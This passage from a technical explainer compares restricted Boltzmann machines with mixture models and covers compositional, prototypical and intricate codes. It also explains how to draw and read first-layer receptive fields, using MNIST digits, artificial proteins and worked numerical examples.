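A model that distinguishes many regions may not model many kinds of image, so Montúfar and Morton also compared the probability distributions that the two models can represent. They found that if $m$ is up to about three-quarters of $n$, a mixture needs $2^m$ components to represent every distribution that an RBM with $n$ binary pixels and $m$ binary hidden units can. If $m$ is at least $n$, it needs between $2^{3n/4}$ and $2^{n-1}$ components, and $2^{n-1}$ are enough to represent any distribution. For an RBM with 784 pixels and 400 hidden units, which has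 about 315,000 parameters, the mixture would need $2^{400}$ components, or roughly $10^{120}$.

Montúfar and Morton prove this by counting strong modes. An image is a strong mode if it is more probable than all the images that differ from it by one pixel combined. A single template of independent pixels has at most one strong mode, and a mixture of $k$ templates has at most $k$. They then construct RBMs with $2^m$ strong modes, using blocks of four pixels. Three hidden units per block are enough to make all eight patterns with an even number of active pixels equally probable and to exclude the other eight.

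The small RBM above has the same property. The unnormalised probability of 1010 is about 22,000, while its four neighbours have about 300 each, or 1,200 in total. All four correct images are strong modes, so a mixture needs at least four components to match what this RBM does with two hidden units.

There are several limits to the result:

- It concerns the most demanding distributions an RBM can represent. A particular trained RBM may be much easier to imitate.
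- RBMs don't always reach $2^m$ strong modes. One with six pixels and five hidden units can't have 32. When Montúfar and Morton trained such a network to produce the 32 even patterns, the best fit they found was still 0.63 bits from the target.
- The advantage doesn't make RBMs strictly better. An RBM with $m$ hidden units has as many parameters as a mixture with $m+1$ components, but if $m$ is between 3 and $n/2$, the mixture can represent some distributions that the RBM can't.
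- Strong modes are only one measure of complexity. Another measure is how strongly the pixels depend on each other overall. By that standard the most complex distribution puts half its probability on one image and half on its exact opposite, which takes a mixture just two components.

The theorem supports the claim that distributed codes can be far more compact, but it doesn't cover learning or what the weights of a distributed code look like.

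### Linear units and the choice of axes

The simplest distributed models have linear units, whose activity is a weighted sum of their inputs with no threshold or other nonlinear function applied. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to compress data, is one example. It finds perpendicular directions in the input space along which the data vary most, and uses each direction as the weights of one unit.

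Subtracting the average image, which is 0.5 everywhere, turns 1010 into (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), and likewise for the others. Two units are enough to reconstruct all four images exactly. One choice of weights is (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), with one unit for each half. Another is (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), whose weights look like whole images. Scaling all the weights to length 1 gives these activities:

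| Image | Half-image weights: left unit | Half-image weights: right unit | Whole-image weights: 1010 unit | Whole-image weights: 1001 unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| 1001 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| 0110 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | −1 |
| 0101 | −0.71 | −0.71 | −1 | 0 |

Each image activates both units with the half-image weights, but only one unit with the whole-image weights. The whole-image code is nearly local, because each unit stands for one image when its activity is positive and for the opposite image when it is negative. But the variance along each of the four directions is 0.5, and both pairs of weights reconstruct the data perfectly, so they are equally good solutions for PCA.

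The two pairs differ by a rotation of 45 degrees, and any other angle works just as well. At 22.5 degrees, one unit has weights of about (0.65, −0.65, 0.27, −0.27), and the image 1010 gives the two units activities of 0.92 and 0.38. These weights don't look like a half or a whole image, but the two units together still contain all the information.

In real data, the variance usually differs between directions, so PCA returns definite axes. But it selects them by variance and makes them perpendicular, and neither constraint favours recognisable parts. According to *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks* (2017), the principal components of MNIST have no simple interpretation, whereas independent component analysis (ICA) finds individual pen strokes in the same digits.

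ICA can distinguish between the two sets of weights in the four-pixel table because it finds units whose activities are statistically independent. With the half-image weights, the left unit's activity gives no information about the right unit's. With the whole-image weights, the activities are uncorrelated but not independent, since exactly one of them is always zero. ICA would therefore produce the half-image weights.

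Other preferences can lead to other axes. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the activities, to make them sparse, favours the whole-image weights, which give a sum of 1 per image, compared with 1.41 for the half-image weights. Doing the same for the weights favours the half-image weights, which have a sum of 1.41 per unit, compared with 2 for the whole-image weights. So to predict which weights a sparse model will favour, we need to know whether it encourages sparse activities or sparse weights. Non-negative matrix factorisation imposes a different condition, that no weight or activity may be negative.

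An RBM has the same ambiguity if its hidden units are linear. Such a unit can take any real value, with an energy cost of $\tfrac12 h_j^2$, and summing over all its values gives

$$p(v) \propto e^{\sum_i b_i v_i+\frac12\sum_j\left(\sum_i w_{ji}v_i\right)^2}$$

Rotating the set of weights leaves the sum of the units' squared inputs unchanged. With half-image weights of size 10, the sum is $100(v_1-v_2)^2+100(v_3-v_4)^2$, and the rotated whole-image weights give the same expression. Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2019), in *Learning Compositional Representations of Interacting Systems with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, conclude that one can't interpret the weights of such units separately.

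Binary hidden units remove this freedom. Suppose we rotate the weights of the binary RBM above to 7.07 times (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), and reset the biases so that the four correct images are again equally probable. The total probability of the correct images falls from 97% to 50%, because an image with one wrong half is now half as probable as a correct one. The half-image weights therefore fit the data better. Nonlinear units allow a single weight image to have a definite meaning, but that meaning may not be simple.

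### Three kinds of code from one architecture

Tubiana and colleagues distinguish three kinds of representation that a nonlinear RBM can learn.

| Representation | Hidden units active for one input | What one unit's weights look like |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical | About one strongly, the rest weakly or not at all | A whole typical input |
| Intricate | Nearly all, weakly | No simple meaning |
| Compositional | Many strongly, but a small share of the layer | A part that many inputs contain |

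A prototypical representation is a local code, although nothing in the architecture forces the units to compete. Compositional and intricate representations are both distributed, but only the compositional ones have readable weights. An intricate representation can carry just as much information about the data, but in slight differences between the activities of many units.

Their explanation starts from how the hidden units affect each other through the pixels. Take two hidden units whose activities $h_1$ and $h_2$ can vary continuously, and let each pixel be +1 or −1. For small activities, the logarithm of their joint probability includes the terms

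$$\frac12\left(\sum_i w_{1i}^2\right)h_1^2 \;-\; \frac12\left(\sum_i w_{1i}^2\,w_{2i}^2\right)h_1^2h_2^2$$

The positive term is self-excitation. An active unit pushes pixels towards its own pattern, and those pixels make the unit more active. The negative term is cross-inhibition, which makes it less likely that both units are strongly active. It exists because a pixel has only two possible values. If one unit has already pushed a pixel all the way to +1, another unit that pushes the same pixel has little left to add. (A further term, $\sum_i w_{1i}w_{2i}\,h_1h_2$, can help or hinder, depending on whether the two units' weights agree in sign.)

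If self-excitation and cross-inhibition are both strong, one unit becomes very active and suppresses the others, producing a winner-take-all code with prototypes. If cross-inhibition dominates, all units stay weakly active and the code is intricate. If self-excitation is strong and cross-inhibition is weak, several units can be strongly active together, which makes the code compositional.

Sparse weights help because they reduce cross-inhibition more than self-excitation. If a fraction $p$ of each unit's weights is non-zero, self-excitation is proportional to $p$. Cross-inhibition depends on the pixels that both units connect to, which are a fraction $p^2$ of all pixels if the connections are random. On MNIST images, two units with dense weights share all 784 pixels. If $p$ is 0.1, each unit connects to about 78 pixels, and the two share about eight. Adding hidden units has the opposite effect,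 because each unit then receives inhibition from more units.

### Strokes from handwritten digits

Tubiana and Monasson (2017), in *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, had already found a compositional representation on MNIST. They converted 60,000 digits to images of 784 black or white pixels and trained an RBM with 400 hidden units to generate digits, without labels. The hidden units were rectified linear units (ReLU), which stay at zero until their input passes a threshold and then increase linearly with the input.

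After training, each unit had positive and negative weights confined to a small area of the image, and its receptive field looked like a simple pen stroke. When the network generated a digit, about 240 of the 400 units were silent, about 20 were strongly active, and most of the rest were weakly active. There is no sharp line between weak and strong activity, so the figure of 20 comes from the participation ratio, an estimate that largely ignores small activities. Different combinations of strokes produced different versions of the same digit, including many that were absent from the training set but close to digits in the test set.

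The weights became sparse through fitting the data, with no penalty forcing them to. All of them started with the same magnitude, so every unit connected equally to every pixel. During training, most weights shrank until they were negligible while the others grew, leaving about 10% effectively non-zero.

Results besides the look of the pictures support reading the units as parts. Starting from any MNIST digit and repeatedly moving to a more probable image led to a stable image only about seven pixels away. *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks*, which describes the same experiment, reports many more of these stable images than hidden units, whereas 400 prototypes would provide only 400 templates. Tubiana and Monasson also found that two stable images differed in fewer pixels when they had more of their strongly active units in common. In longer runs,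 the RBM sometimes changed one digit into another by replacing a few strokes at a time, passing through well-drawn but ambiguous digits.

RBMs with binary or rectified hidden units generated realistic digits, whereas RBMs with linear hidden units fitted the data less well.

### What random weights predict

Tubiana and Monasson analysed RBMs with random weights to find out when compositional representations are possible in general. Each weight is zero with probability $1-p$, and otherwise $+1/\sqrt N$ or $-1/\sqrt N$ with equal probability, where $N$ is the number of pixels. They used methods from statistical physics to derive the typical behaviour of very large networks.

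The analysis finds three phases that match the three kinds of code. In the ferromagnetic phase, one hidden unit is strongly active and the image closely follows its weights, as with a prototype. In the spin-glass phase, all units are weakly active, as in an intricate representation. The compositional phase appears if the weights are sparse enough, and the number $L$ of strongly active units then follows

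$$L \approx \frac{\ell}{p}$$

where $\ell$ is a constant that depends on the other settings. The sparser the weights, the more units it takes to make an image. This makes intuitive sense, since a unit that touches only a tenth of the pixels can't determine a whole image alone. The MNIST network had about 20 strongly active units and a $p$ of about 0.1, so a typical pixel was connected to about two of them.

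The weakly active units add noise. Each contributes little to a pixel, but there are many of them, and if the hidden layer is too large relative to the image, their combined noise outweighs the input from the strongly active units and pushes the network into the spin-glass phase. The thresholds of rectified units prevent this by setting the output of weakly driven units to zero, so the compositional phase needs sufficiently high thresholds as well as sparse weights. It also needs pixel biases that keep the right share of pixels on.

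Tubiana and Monasson tested the theory by training many RBMs on MNIST with penalties of different strength, which gave different values of $p$. The number of strongly active units agreed well with the predicted $1/p$ relationship. The theory was less accurate in predicting how closely each active unit's weights matched the image, partly because pixels near the border connect to few hidden units and central pixels to many. The predictions improved once the random weights included this difference.

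The theory shows that compositional representations can exist, but not that training will find them, as *Restricted Boltzmann Machine, recent advances and mean-field theory* (2020) stresses. Tubiana and colleagues add that sparse random weights are sufficient for a compositional code but may not be necessary, because dense, correlated weights could perhaps also produce one.

### Artificial proteins

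On other data, training alone didn't produce a compositional code. Tubiana and colleagues studied artificial proteins, chains of 27 amino acids that fold into a cube of 3 by 3 by 3 sites. They generated 36,000 sequences that reliably fold into one particular shape. Only neighbouring amino acids interact in these proteins, so they knew which pairs of sites a meaningful part should connect.

Without a penalty on the weights, the RBM learned dense weights and an intricate representation. As the researchers increased the penalty, the weights became sparser and the fit to the training sequences got worse, as expected. But the fit to new sequences declined only slightly until the penalty was quite strong, and then dropped sharply. Many sets of weights therefore modelled the proteins about equally well, but only some were readable. A good fit to the data is not evidence that the weights have a simple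 meaning.

With a penalty just below the point of the sharp drop, most of the parts matched the protein's structure. Of 100 hidden units, 49 concentrated on two sites, and in 47 of those the sites touch in the folded protein. Another 18 concentrated on three sites, 16 of them correctly. Sparse PCA, a variant of PCA that also penalises non-zero weights, produced features that looked just as tidy, but only 15 of its 25 pairs and 3 of its 24 triplets were correct. Tubiana and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to the need to reconstruct every sequence completely from a few units, which makes sparse PCA group sites in whatever way gives the best compression. A confined receptive field can therefore look like a part without matching any structure in the data.

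The weights also depended on the size of the hidden layer. With a single hidden unit, they extended over the whole protein and resembled the first principal component. With more units, each one concentrated on fewer sites, and the number of strongly active units per sequence rose from about one to many. Beyond about 100 units, the parts couldn't get any smaller, and most new units duplicated existing ones. The number of distinct strongly active units per sequence levelled off at about 12, which suggests that it depends more on the data than on the size of the network.

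Adding units in competitive learning turns grey averages into sharper images of whole patterns, but in these RBMs it turned patterns that covered the whole input into small parts. Retraining a network with a larger hidden layer can therefore help show whether an ambiguous picture comes from a local or a distributed representation. However, the protein results come from a single dataset and a fixed penalty.

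### The cost of forcing parts

If a penalty can make an RBM compositional, then finding parts in a penalised network doesn't prove that the data consist of parts. Tubiana and colleagues suggest checking how much sparse weights worsen the fit. For the artificial proteins, they barely worsened it, which the researchers take as a sign that the data are intrinsically compositional. They warn that sparse weights fit significantly worse when the data cluster around prototypes.

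A smaller version of the four-pixel dataset shows why. Suppose only 1010 and 0101 occur, equally often. The halves are no longer independent, because the left one determines the right one. A single hidden unit with dense weights proportional to (1, −1, 1, −1) can put almost all the probability on these two images. If every hidden unit is restricted to one half of the image, the halves are independent under the model, however many units there are. Its best fit then gives a quarter of the probability to each of 1010, 1001, 0110 and 0101. Half of the images it generates never occur in the dataset, and each real image has half the probability it should, a loss of one bit per image.

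Real datasets can contain both kinds of structure. Tubiana and colleagues note that an RBM trained on complex data with a fixed penalty may have some units that behave as parts and others as prototypes. In such a network, the receptive fields of a few selected units may not be typical of the layer.

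## How to draw the receptive fields of a first layer

Drawing the receptive fields of a first hidden layer takes a few lines of code, but the result depends on which numbers you draw, how you colour them and which units you pick. Some choices make a part look like a whole image, or make a unit that has learned nothing seem to have learned something.

### From weights to an image

To draw a unit's receptive field, we arrange all its incoming weights in the layout of the input. For MNIST, this means cutting a list of 784 numbers into 28 rows of 28. Programs differ in whether they store images row by row or column by column, so it helps to send a training image through the same code and check that it comes out as a digit. They also differ in whether a unit's weights form a row or a column of the weight matrix. If the hidden layer also has 784 units, mixing these up produces meaningless pictures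 without an error message.

Some networks have more than one weight per pixel. One of the four networks that Ravichandran and colleagues compared is BCPNN, a brain-inspired network whose hidden units compete in groups. It has two input units for each pixel, one for "on" and one for "off", and a pixel of brightness $v$ gives them activities of $v$ and $1-v$. Together they contribute

$$v\,w_{\text{on}} + (1-v)\,w_{\text{off}} = w_{\text{off}} + v\,(w_{\text{on}}-w_{\text{off}})$$

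to a hidden unit. The difference $w_{\text{on}}-w_{\text{off}}$ does the job of an ordinary weight, so it is the number to draw.

### The colour scale

Positive and negative weights have opposite effects, so the colour scale should be centred on zero, with a different colour on each side. Ravichandran and colleagues use red for positive weights, white for zero and blue for negative. Shades of grey also work. Positive weights are white and negative ones black in *The weights learned by the 100 hidden units*, a University of Toronto lecture slide about a network that reconstructs handwritten twos.

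Plotting programs often map the lowest value to one end of the scale and the highest to the other. If one unit's weights run from −0.2 to 1 and another's from −1 to 0.2, zero lies 17% of the way up the first scale and 83% of the way up the second. In grayscale, pixels with no effect on either unit look almost black in one picture and almost white in the other. Running the scale from $-m$ to $m$, where $m$ is the largest absolute weight, puts zero in the middle of both. Stretching the positive and negative sides separately does too, but on a red-blue scale the darkest red and the darkest blue may then stand for weights of very different sizes.

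The probabilities $\theta_{kd}$ of a Bernoulli mixture run from 0 to 1, so they need a plain grey scale. To compare them with the weights of another network, you can convert each one to $\log\frac{\theta_{kd}}{1-\theta_{kd}}$, which is the weight of pixel $d$ in the log probability that component $k$ gives an image. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 become −2.2, 0 and 2.2.

You can draw the units on separate scales or a shared one. Suppose one unit's weights reach 2, while another's reach only 0.02 because it has hardly learned. With separate scales, the second picture is as vivid as the first, and leftover randomness can look like structure. A shared scale correctly leaves the second picture blank, but a third unit with a single weight of 20 would make the first picture nearly blank too.

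A shared scale is the better default for comparing units within a layer. One can cap it at a value that, say, 99% of the weights stay below, and print the overall size of each unit's weights beside its picture. Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2019), in *Learning protein constitutive motifs from sequence data*, print this number for every unit they draw. Some software removes the differences in size between units. The R function *visualize.hidden.units* plots the image that activates an autoencoder unit most strongly among all images of limited length (the square root of the sum of squared pixel values). The weighted sum $\sum_i w_i x_i$ is largest when $x$ is proportional to $w$, so the result is the unit's weight image, rescaled to the same length as every other unit's.

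A shared colour scale is rarely practical across networks. In Ravichandran and colleagues' comparison, the weights of the RBM and of Krotov and Hopfield's network lay in a far narrower range than those of BCPNN and the autoencoder. The researchers therefore scaled each network separately, so readers can compare the shapes across the four sets of pictures but not the strength of the colours.

Even within a layer, the size of the weights can be misleading. In an autoencoder with rectified linear units, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and threshold by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the autoencoder's output unchanged, but makes the unit look ten times as strong when all units are drawn on a shared scale. Multiplying each unit's incoming weights by the norm of its outgoing weight vector before drawing them removes this ambiguity.

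### Which units to draw

If a layer is too large to show in full, the figure should show a random sample of its units and give both the sample size and the total. Ravichandran and colleagues drew 60 random units out of 3,000 for each of three networks. If 5% of the units in such a layer were of some unusual kind, a sample of 60 would miss all of them less than 5% of the time. If only 1% were, it would miss all of them more than half the time.

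Choosing units by hand is fine for explaining what a unit can represent, if the selection is explicit. Tubiana and colleagues, studying natural proteins, drew five of 100 units in the main figure and the other 95 in a supplement. They favoured units with large weights, sparse weights or several distinct peaks in their input, as well as units that matched earlier biological findings and differed from one another. Because they selected partly for sparse weights, the five pictures aren't evidence that the layer's weights are generally sparse. Using receptive fields to tell parts from prototypes requires the other 95 as well.

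The sample should also include dead units, which are not active for any training input. In a winner-take-all layer, a dead unit keeps its random starting weights. If training includes weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all weights, a dead unit's weights may instead fade towards zero, so that it looks blank on a scale shared with other units but noisy on its own scale. Leaving dead units out makes the layer seem larger than it is, which can hide a shortage of competing units. Identifying a dead unit requires counting how often it is active, because the working units of an intricate representation can look just as noisy.

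### Missing connections and small patches

If white represents zero, an unconnected pixel looks the same as a connected pixel with zero weight. In BCPNN, each group of hidden units connects to only 8% of the input, or about 63 of 784 pixels, and training changes which pixels these are. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore draw each group's connections separately, as a black mask beside the weight images of its units. The weight images show what the units respond to within the connected area marked by the mask.

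When a unit receives only a small patch of the image, enlarging the patch to fill a frame may also make it look like a complete pattern. A six-by-six-pixel patch, for example, covers less than 5% of an MNIST image. Drawing the patch at its true size inside an outline of the whole image avoids this problem.

Some pixels near the corners of MNIST images are never on. In an autoencoder, the encoder weights from these pixels get no learning signal, so without weight decay they keep their random starting values. The resulting speckle around the edge of a weight image is unrelated to what the unit has learned.

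### Undoing the preprocessing

Researchers often transform images before training, so the weights apply to the transformed pixels. The autoencoder exercise in *Deep learning*, a blog tutorial, subtracts the average patch and applies ZCA whitening, which makes the pixels uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. The code saves the average and the whitening matrix with the learned features because later steps have to repeat the preprocessing. Drawing the features correctly also requires the matrix.

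Let $\mu$ be the average image and $P$ the matrix, so that the network receives $z = P(x-\mu)$. A unit with weights $w$ then computes

$$w^{\top}z = (P^{\top}w)^{\top}x - w^{\top}P\mu$$

The last term is the same for every image, so it only shifts the threshold, and the unit's weights on the original pixels are $P^{\top}w$. If the unit also has outgoing weights $d$ that rebuild the whitened image $z$, adding $d$ to $z$ changes the original image by $P^{-1}d$, so the outgoing weights need to be multiplied by $P^{-1}$ instead of $P^{\top}$.

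Take two neighbouring pixels, each with a variance of 2.5 and with a covariance of 1.5 between them. The ZCA matrix and its inverse are

$$P = \begin{pmatrix}0.75 & -0.25\\ -0.25 & 0.75\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

A unit with incoming and outgoing weights of (1, 0) on the transformed pixels involves both original pixels, although those weights seem to involve only the first. On the original pixels, its incoming weights are (0.75, −0.25), so it compares the first pixel with the second. Its outgoing weights are (1.5, 0.5), so it brightens both.

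### Encoder weights, decoder weights and average inputs

An autoencoder has two sets of weights. The encoder weights run from the image to the hidden units and show what activates each unit. The decoder weights run from the hidden units to the reconstruction and show what each unit adds to it. In an RBM the two sets are the same, and some methods have only one. Sparse dictionaries, as Tubiana and colleagues note, find the hidden units' activities by solving an optimisation problem for each input, so the only weights to draw are the decoder weights.

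A third option is to average real inputs, weighted by how active the unit is for each. If $y_n$ is the unit's activity for image $x_n$ and is never negative, the average is

$$\bar x_{\text{active}} = \frac{\sum_n y_n x_n}{\sum_n y_n}$$

With digits, the average image weighted by a unit's activity tends to look like a blurred digit for almost any unit, because all the images have ink near the centre. Subtracting the unweighted average of the whole dataset removes this shared pattern. The result equals $\operatorname{Cov}(x,y)/\bar y$, the covariance of each pixel with the unit's activity, divided by the unit's average activity.

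In competitive learning, the weights are already an average of the inputs once training has settled, so this picture adds little. In other networks, it can reveal differences that the weights don't show. For example, our four-pixel whole-image code became distributed when we lowered its thresholds without changing the weights. After subtraction, the average input for the 1010 unit is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) with the high threshold and (0.17, −0.17, 0.17, −0.17) with the low one. The second picture has the same pattern as the first at about a third of the contrast, which is visible only if both are drawn on the same scale.

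### Weights where there is no signal

Encoder weights can be large for pixels that carry nothing the unit represents. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains the problem for brain recordings, where researchers had been reading classifier weights as maps of brain function. Its simplest example has two measurement channels, which we can treat as pixels. Pixel 1 carries a signal plus noise, and pixel 2 carries only the same noise. Subtracting pixel 2 from pixel 1 recovers the signal exactly, so the best detector has weights of (1, −1).

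Suppose the signal is 1 or −1 and the noise is 2 or −2, with all four combinations equally common:

| Signal | Noise | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Activity (pixel 1 − pixel 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Every column has a mean of zero, so the covariance of a pixel with the activity is the average of their products. For pixel 1 it is (3 − 1 − 1 + 3)/4 = 1, and for pixel 2 it is (2 − 2 − 2 + 2)/4 = 0. The covariance picture is (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in pixel 1, while the weight image gives both pixels equal strength.

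Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and the covariance picture a pattern. A filter has to both pick up the signal and cancel the noise, and one can't tell from a single weight which of these it is for. Misleading weights can also be large and positive. In another of their examples, the means of two classes differ by 3 in the first channel and are equal in the second, but the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier has weights in the ratio (1, 2), with the larger weight on the channel that contains no information about the class, while the pattern is again (1, 0). The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

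Filters and patterns have the same shape when the pixels are uncorrelated and vary equally. Neighbouring pixels in natural images are strongly correlated, so the two could differ in any first layer. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, tested this in VGG-16, a deep network for classifying photographs. For every unit, they removed from each input the part that supposedly carried the unit's signal, and measured how well the remainder still predicted the unit's output. In the first layer, removing the part along the weights took away some of the information, which they read as a sign that filters and patterns are similar there. In higher layers, it took away hardly more than removing the part along a random direction. Weight images are therefore much more reliable in the first layer of this network than in higher layers, although a network with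 larger receptive fields or different data could behave differently.

For rectified units, Kindermans and colleagues estimate the pattern from the inputs that turn the unit on, because the weights only have to cancel the noise in those. If $y$ is the weighted sum before rectification, the pattern is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_+[xy]-\mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_+$ is an average over the inputs that turn the unit on and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over all inputs.

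### When average inputs make parts look whole

Covariance pictures can make a unit that detects a part look like one that detects a prototype, because they also show pixels that are correlated with the unit's inputs but not connected to it. Suppose the images 1010 and 0101 each make up 40% of the four-pixel dataset, and 1001 and 0110 make up 10% each. The left-10 unit has weights of (1, −1, 0, 0), so it takes no input from the right half. But 80% of the images that turn it on also have 10 on the right, so its average input, after subtracting the overall average, is (0.5, −0.5, 0.3, −0.3). The picture looks like the whole image 1010 with the right half slightly faded.

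Likewise, if a unit responds to the crossbar of a seven, its average input will also show the stem, because the two strokes usually occur together.

Considering all the units jointly solves this. Let $C_{xy}$ hold the covariances between pixels and units, and $C_{yy}$ those between the units. The corrected patterns are the columns of

$$A = C_{xy}\,C_{yy}^{-1}$$

For linear units with weights $W$ and pixel covariances $\Sigma_x$, this equals $\Sigma_x W C_{yy}^{-1}$, which Haufe and colleagues prove to be the only set of patterns that leaves a remainder uncorrelated with the units. Applied to the left-10 and right-10 units, it gives the left one a pattern of (1, −1, 0, 0), with nothing on the right. (The other two half-image units are exact opposites of these, so including them would make $C_{yy}$ impossible to invert.)

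The matrix $A$ is also the linear decoder that reconstructs the inputs with the smallest squared error, so the decoder weights of a well-trained autoencoder with a linear output layer are already close to these patterns. For other networks, it helps to draw the weights and the average input side by side. If a pixel has a large weight but doesn't stand out in the average, the weight probably cancels noise. A pixel that stands out in the average but has no weight is merely correlated with what the unit detects.

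### Projective fields

What a unit does also depends on where its output goes. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a network to determine the curvature of simple surfaces from shaded images. Its units developed receptive fields much like those of neurons in the visual cortex that researchers commonly interpret as edge or bar detectors. Nobody had associated such receptive fields with shading, and pictures of them alone would not have suggested the connection. Lehky and Sejnowski therefore proposed also looking at a unit's projective field, its connections to units in later stages.

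In an autoencoder with one hidden layer, a unit's decoder weights are its projective field, and one can draw them as an image. In a digit classifier, a unit's outgoing weights lead to the ten labels, so a small bar chart next to the receptive field is enough to show them. For example, two units could have the same vertical stroke as their receptive field, and the charts could show that one unit is evidence for a 1 and the other is evidence against a 0.

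### Inputs that are not images

A fully connected network does not use the layout of the pixels. If we shuffled the pixels of every MNIST image in the same way, it would learn just as well, but its weight images would look like noise until we reversed the shuffle. The person plotting the weights supplies the layout, and for other kinds of data has to find a suitable way to arrange them.

The sites of a protein have an order, but each site can hold any of 20 amino acids or a gap. One of Tubiana and colleagues' RBMs models the Kunitz domain, a stretch of 53 sites found in proteins that block certain enzymes, so each hidden unit has 53 × 21 = 1,113 weights. The researchers draw these weights as a weight logo, which is a row of stacked letters. Each letter stands for an amino acid, and its height shows the size of the weight. Positive weights go above a horizontal axis and negative weights below,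 and colours mark chemical properties such as electric charge. In one logo, the tall letters are at sites 45 and 49. On one side of the axis, they pair a positive charge at site 45 with a negative charge at site 49, and on the other side the charges are swapped. In both arrangements, electrical attraction holds the two sites together.

The zero line of a logo is partly a convention. Each site has exactly one of the 21 options, so adding the same number to all 21 of a site's weights changes the unit's input equally for every protein, and adjusting the threshold cancels the change. Weights of (2, 1, 0) for three options are therefore equivalent to (1, 0, −1), but only the second logo has a letter below the axis. A common convention is to shift the weights at each site so that they add up to zero.

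Whether a receptive field looks confined also depends on the layout. Another Kunitz unit concentrates on sites 11 and 35, which are far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein, so Tubiana and colleagues also mark the important sites on a three-dimensional model. They mark a site if its absolute weights add up to more than a threshold. The threshold is 1.5 for three of the units and 0.5 for another, so equally prominent marks don't mean equally large weights. *Generative and interpretable machine learning for aptamer design and analysis* also uses logos, for short strands of DNA, with letters for the nucleotides.

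Genes in a table of activity levels and words in a vocabulary have no natural order. The simplest display is a list of the inputs with the largest positive and negative weights, along with those weights. For molecules, if each input records the presence of a chemical fragment, one can draw the fragments themselves. A top-ten list doesn't show whether the remaining 20,000 weights are zero or almost as large as the ones listed, so it should also give the number of inputs that account for, say, 90% of the sum of squared weights. A heat map should use the same order of inputs for all units, for example with genes grouped by known function, because sorting the inputs separately for each unit would make every unit appear to concentrate on one compact group.

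### What a published figure should state

- Whether it shows encoder weights, decoder weights, average inputs or covariances, and whether the average image has been subtracted.
- The values at both ends of the colour scale, the colour of zero, any cap, and whether units share the scale.
- How many units it shows out of how many, and how the researchers chose them.
- How many units in the layer are dead, and whether the sample could include them.
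- How much of the input each frame covers, and which connections are missing.
- What preprocessing came before training, and whether the drawing reverses it.
- For inputs that are not images, what determines their order and where zero lies.

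## How to read the pictures

A reader can tell parts from prototypes in a figure of receptive fields by checking how much of the input each field covers, how closely it resembles a whole training example, how much the fields of different units overlap, and whether the fields together cover the input. Prototypes overlap heavily because each one covers most of the input, while parts are small enough that it takes many of them to cover the input once.

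### What to look for

Area is the easiest of these to measure. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, scores how concentrated a list of $n$ weights is:

$$\text{sparseness}(w) = \frac{\sqrt n - \sum_i |w_i| \Big/ \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}{\sqrt n - 1}$$

The score is 0 if all the weights have the same size and 1 if only one weight differs from zero. For an MNIST image of 784 pixels, a unit with 78 equal weights and the rest zero scores 0.71, and a unit with 392 equal weights and the rest zero scores 0.30. The score does not depend on where the weights are, so one still has to look at the picture to tell a compact stroke from 78 scattered pixels.

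One can judge likeness by placing each field next to the training image that correlates most strongly with it and checking how much of the digit is missing from the field. This check is more useful than the correlation alone, which can mislead because a part also correlates with the images that contain it. For example, a 20-pixel stroke inside a digit with 100 ink pixels has a correlation of 0.42 with the whole digit.

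Interpreting overlap takes some care with digits, because nearly all of them have ink near the centre. Two prototypes therefore share many pixels even if they show different digits, whereas two strokes often share none. Units whose fields match almost everywhere are probably duplicates, which can occur in either kind of code.

Coverage is a property of the whole set of receptive fields, but a sample is usually enough to check it. If each field covers a random tenth of an MNIST image, 60 fields leave only one or two of the 784 pixels uncovered on average. A large gap in the middle of the image would mean that the layer ignores that area or that the sample missed a different kind of unit.

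### Four networks, one dataset

The fairest test of the visual rule compares networks that learned from the same data. In the comparison by Ravichandran and colleagues, every network had 3,000 hidden units and learned from the same 60,000 MNIST images without labels. One of the four, BCPNN, mixes local and distributed codes. The other three gave these results, with accuracies averaged over ten runs:

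| Network | Receptive fields on MNIST | Test accuracy, MNIST | Test accuracy, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBM | Confined | 97.67% | 86.06% |
| Autoencoder | Confined | 97.78% | 86.12% |
| Krotov-Hopfield | Whole-image, with positive and negative areas | 97.39% | 85.10% |

The pictures fit the rule. The RBM and the autoencoder, which have no competition between hidden units, had small fields that together spanned the image. The fields of the Krotov-Hopfield network, which does have competition, resembled entire digits. But Ravichandran and colleagues judged this by eye from their samples of 60 units and report no measure of the fields' area or likeness to digits. The networks also differed in ways other than competition. For instance, the autoencoder penalised the activity of its hidden units, and the researchers chose the strength of the penalty to maximise accuracy on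 held-out images.

To measure accuracy, the researchers trained a linear classifier with labels on each network's hidden activities. The accuracies don't show which code a network uses, because networks with whole-digit fields and networks with confined fields scored within 0.4 percentage points of each other on MNIST. The choice of classifier mattered more. Krotov and Hopfield had reported about 98.5% for their network using a nonlinear classifier.

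### Why the Krotov-Hopfield fields have negative areas

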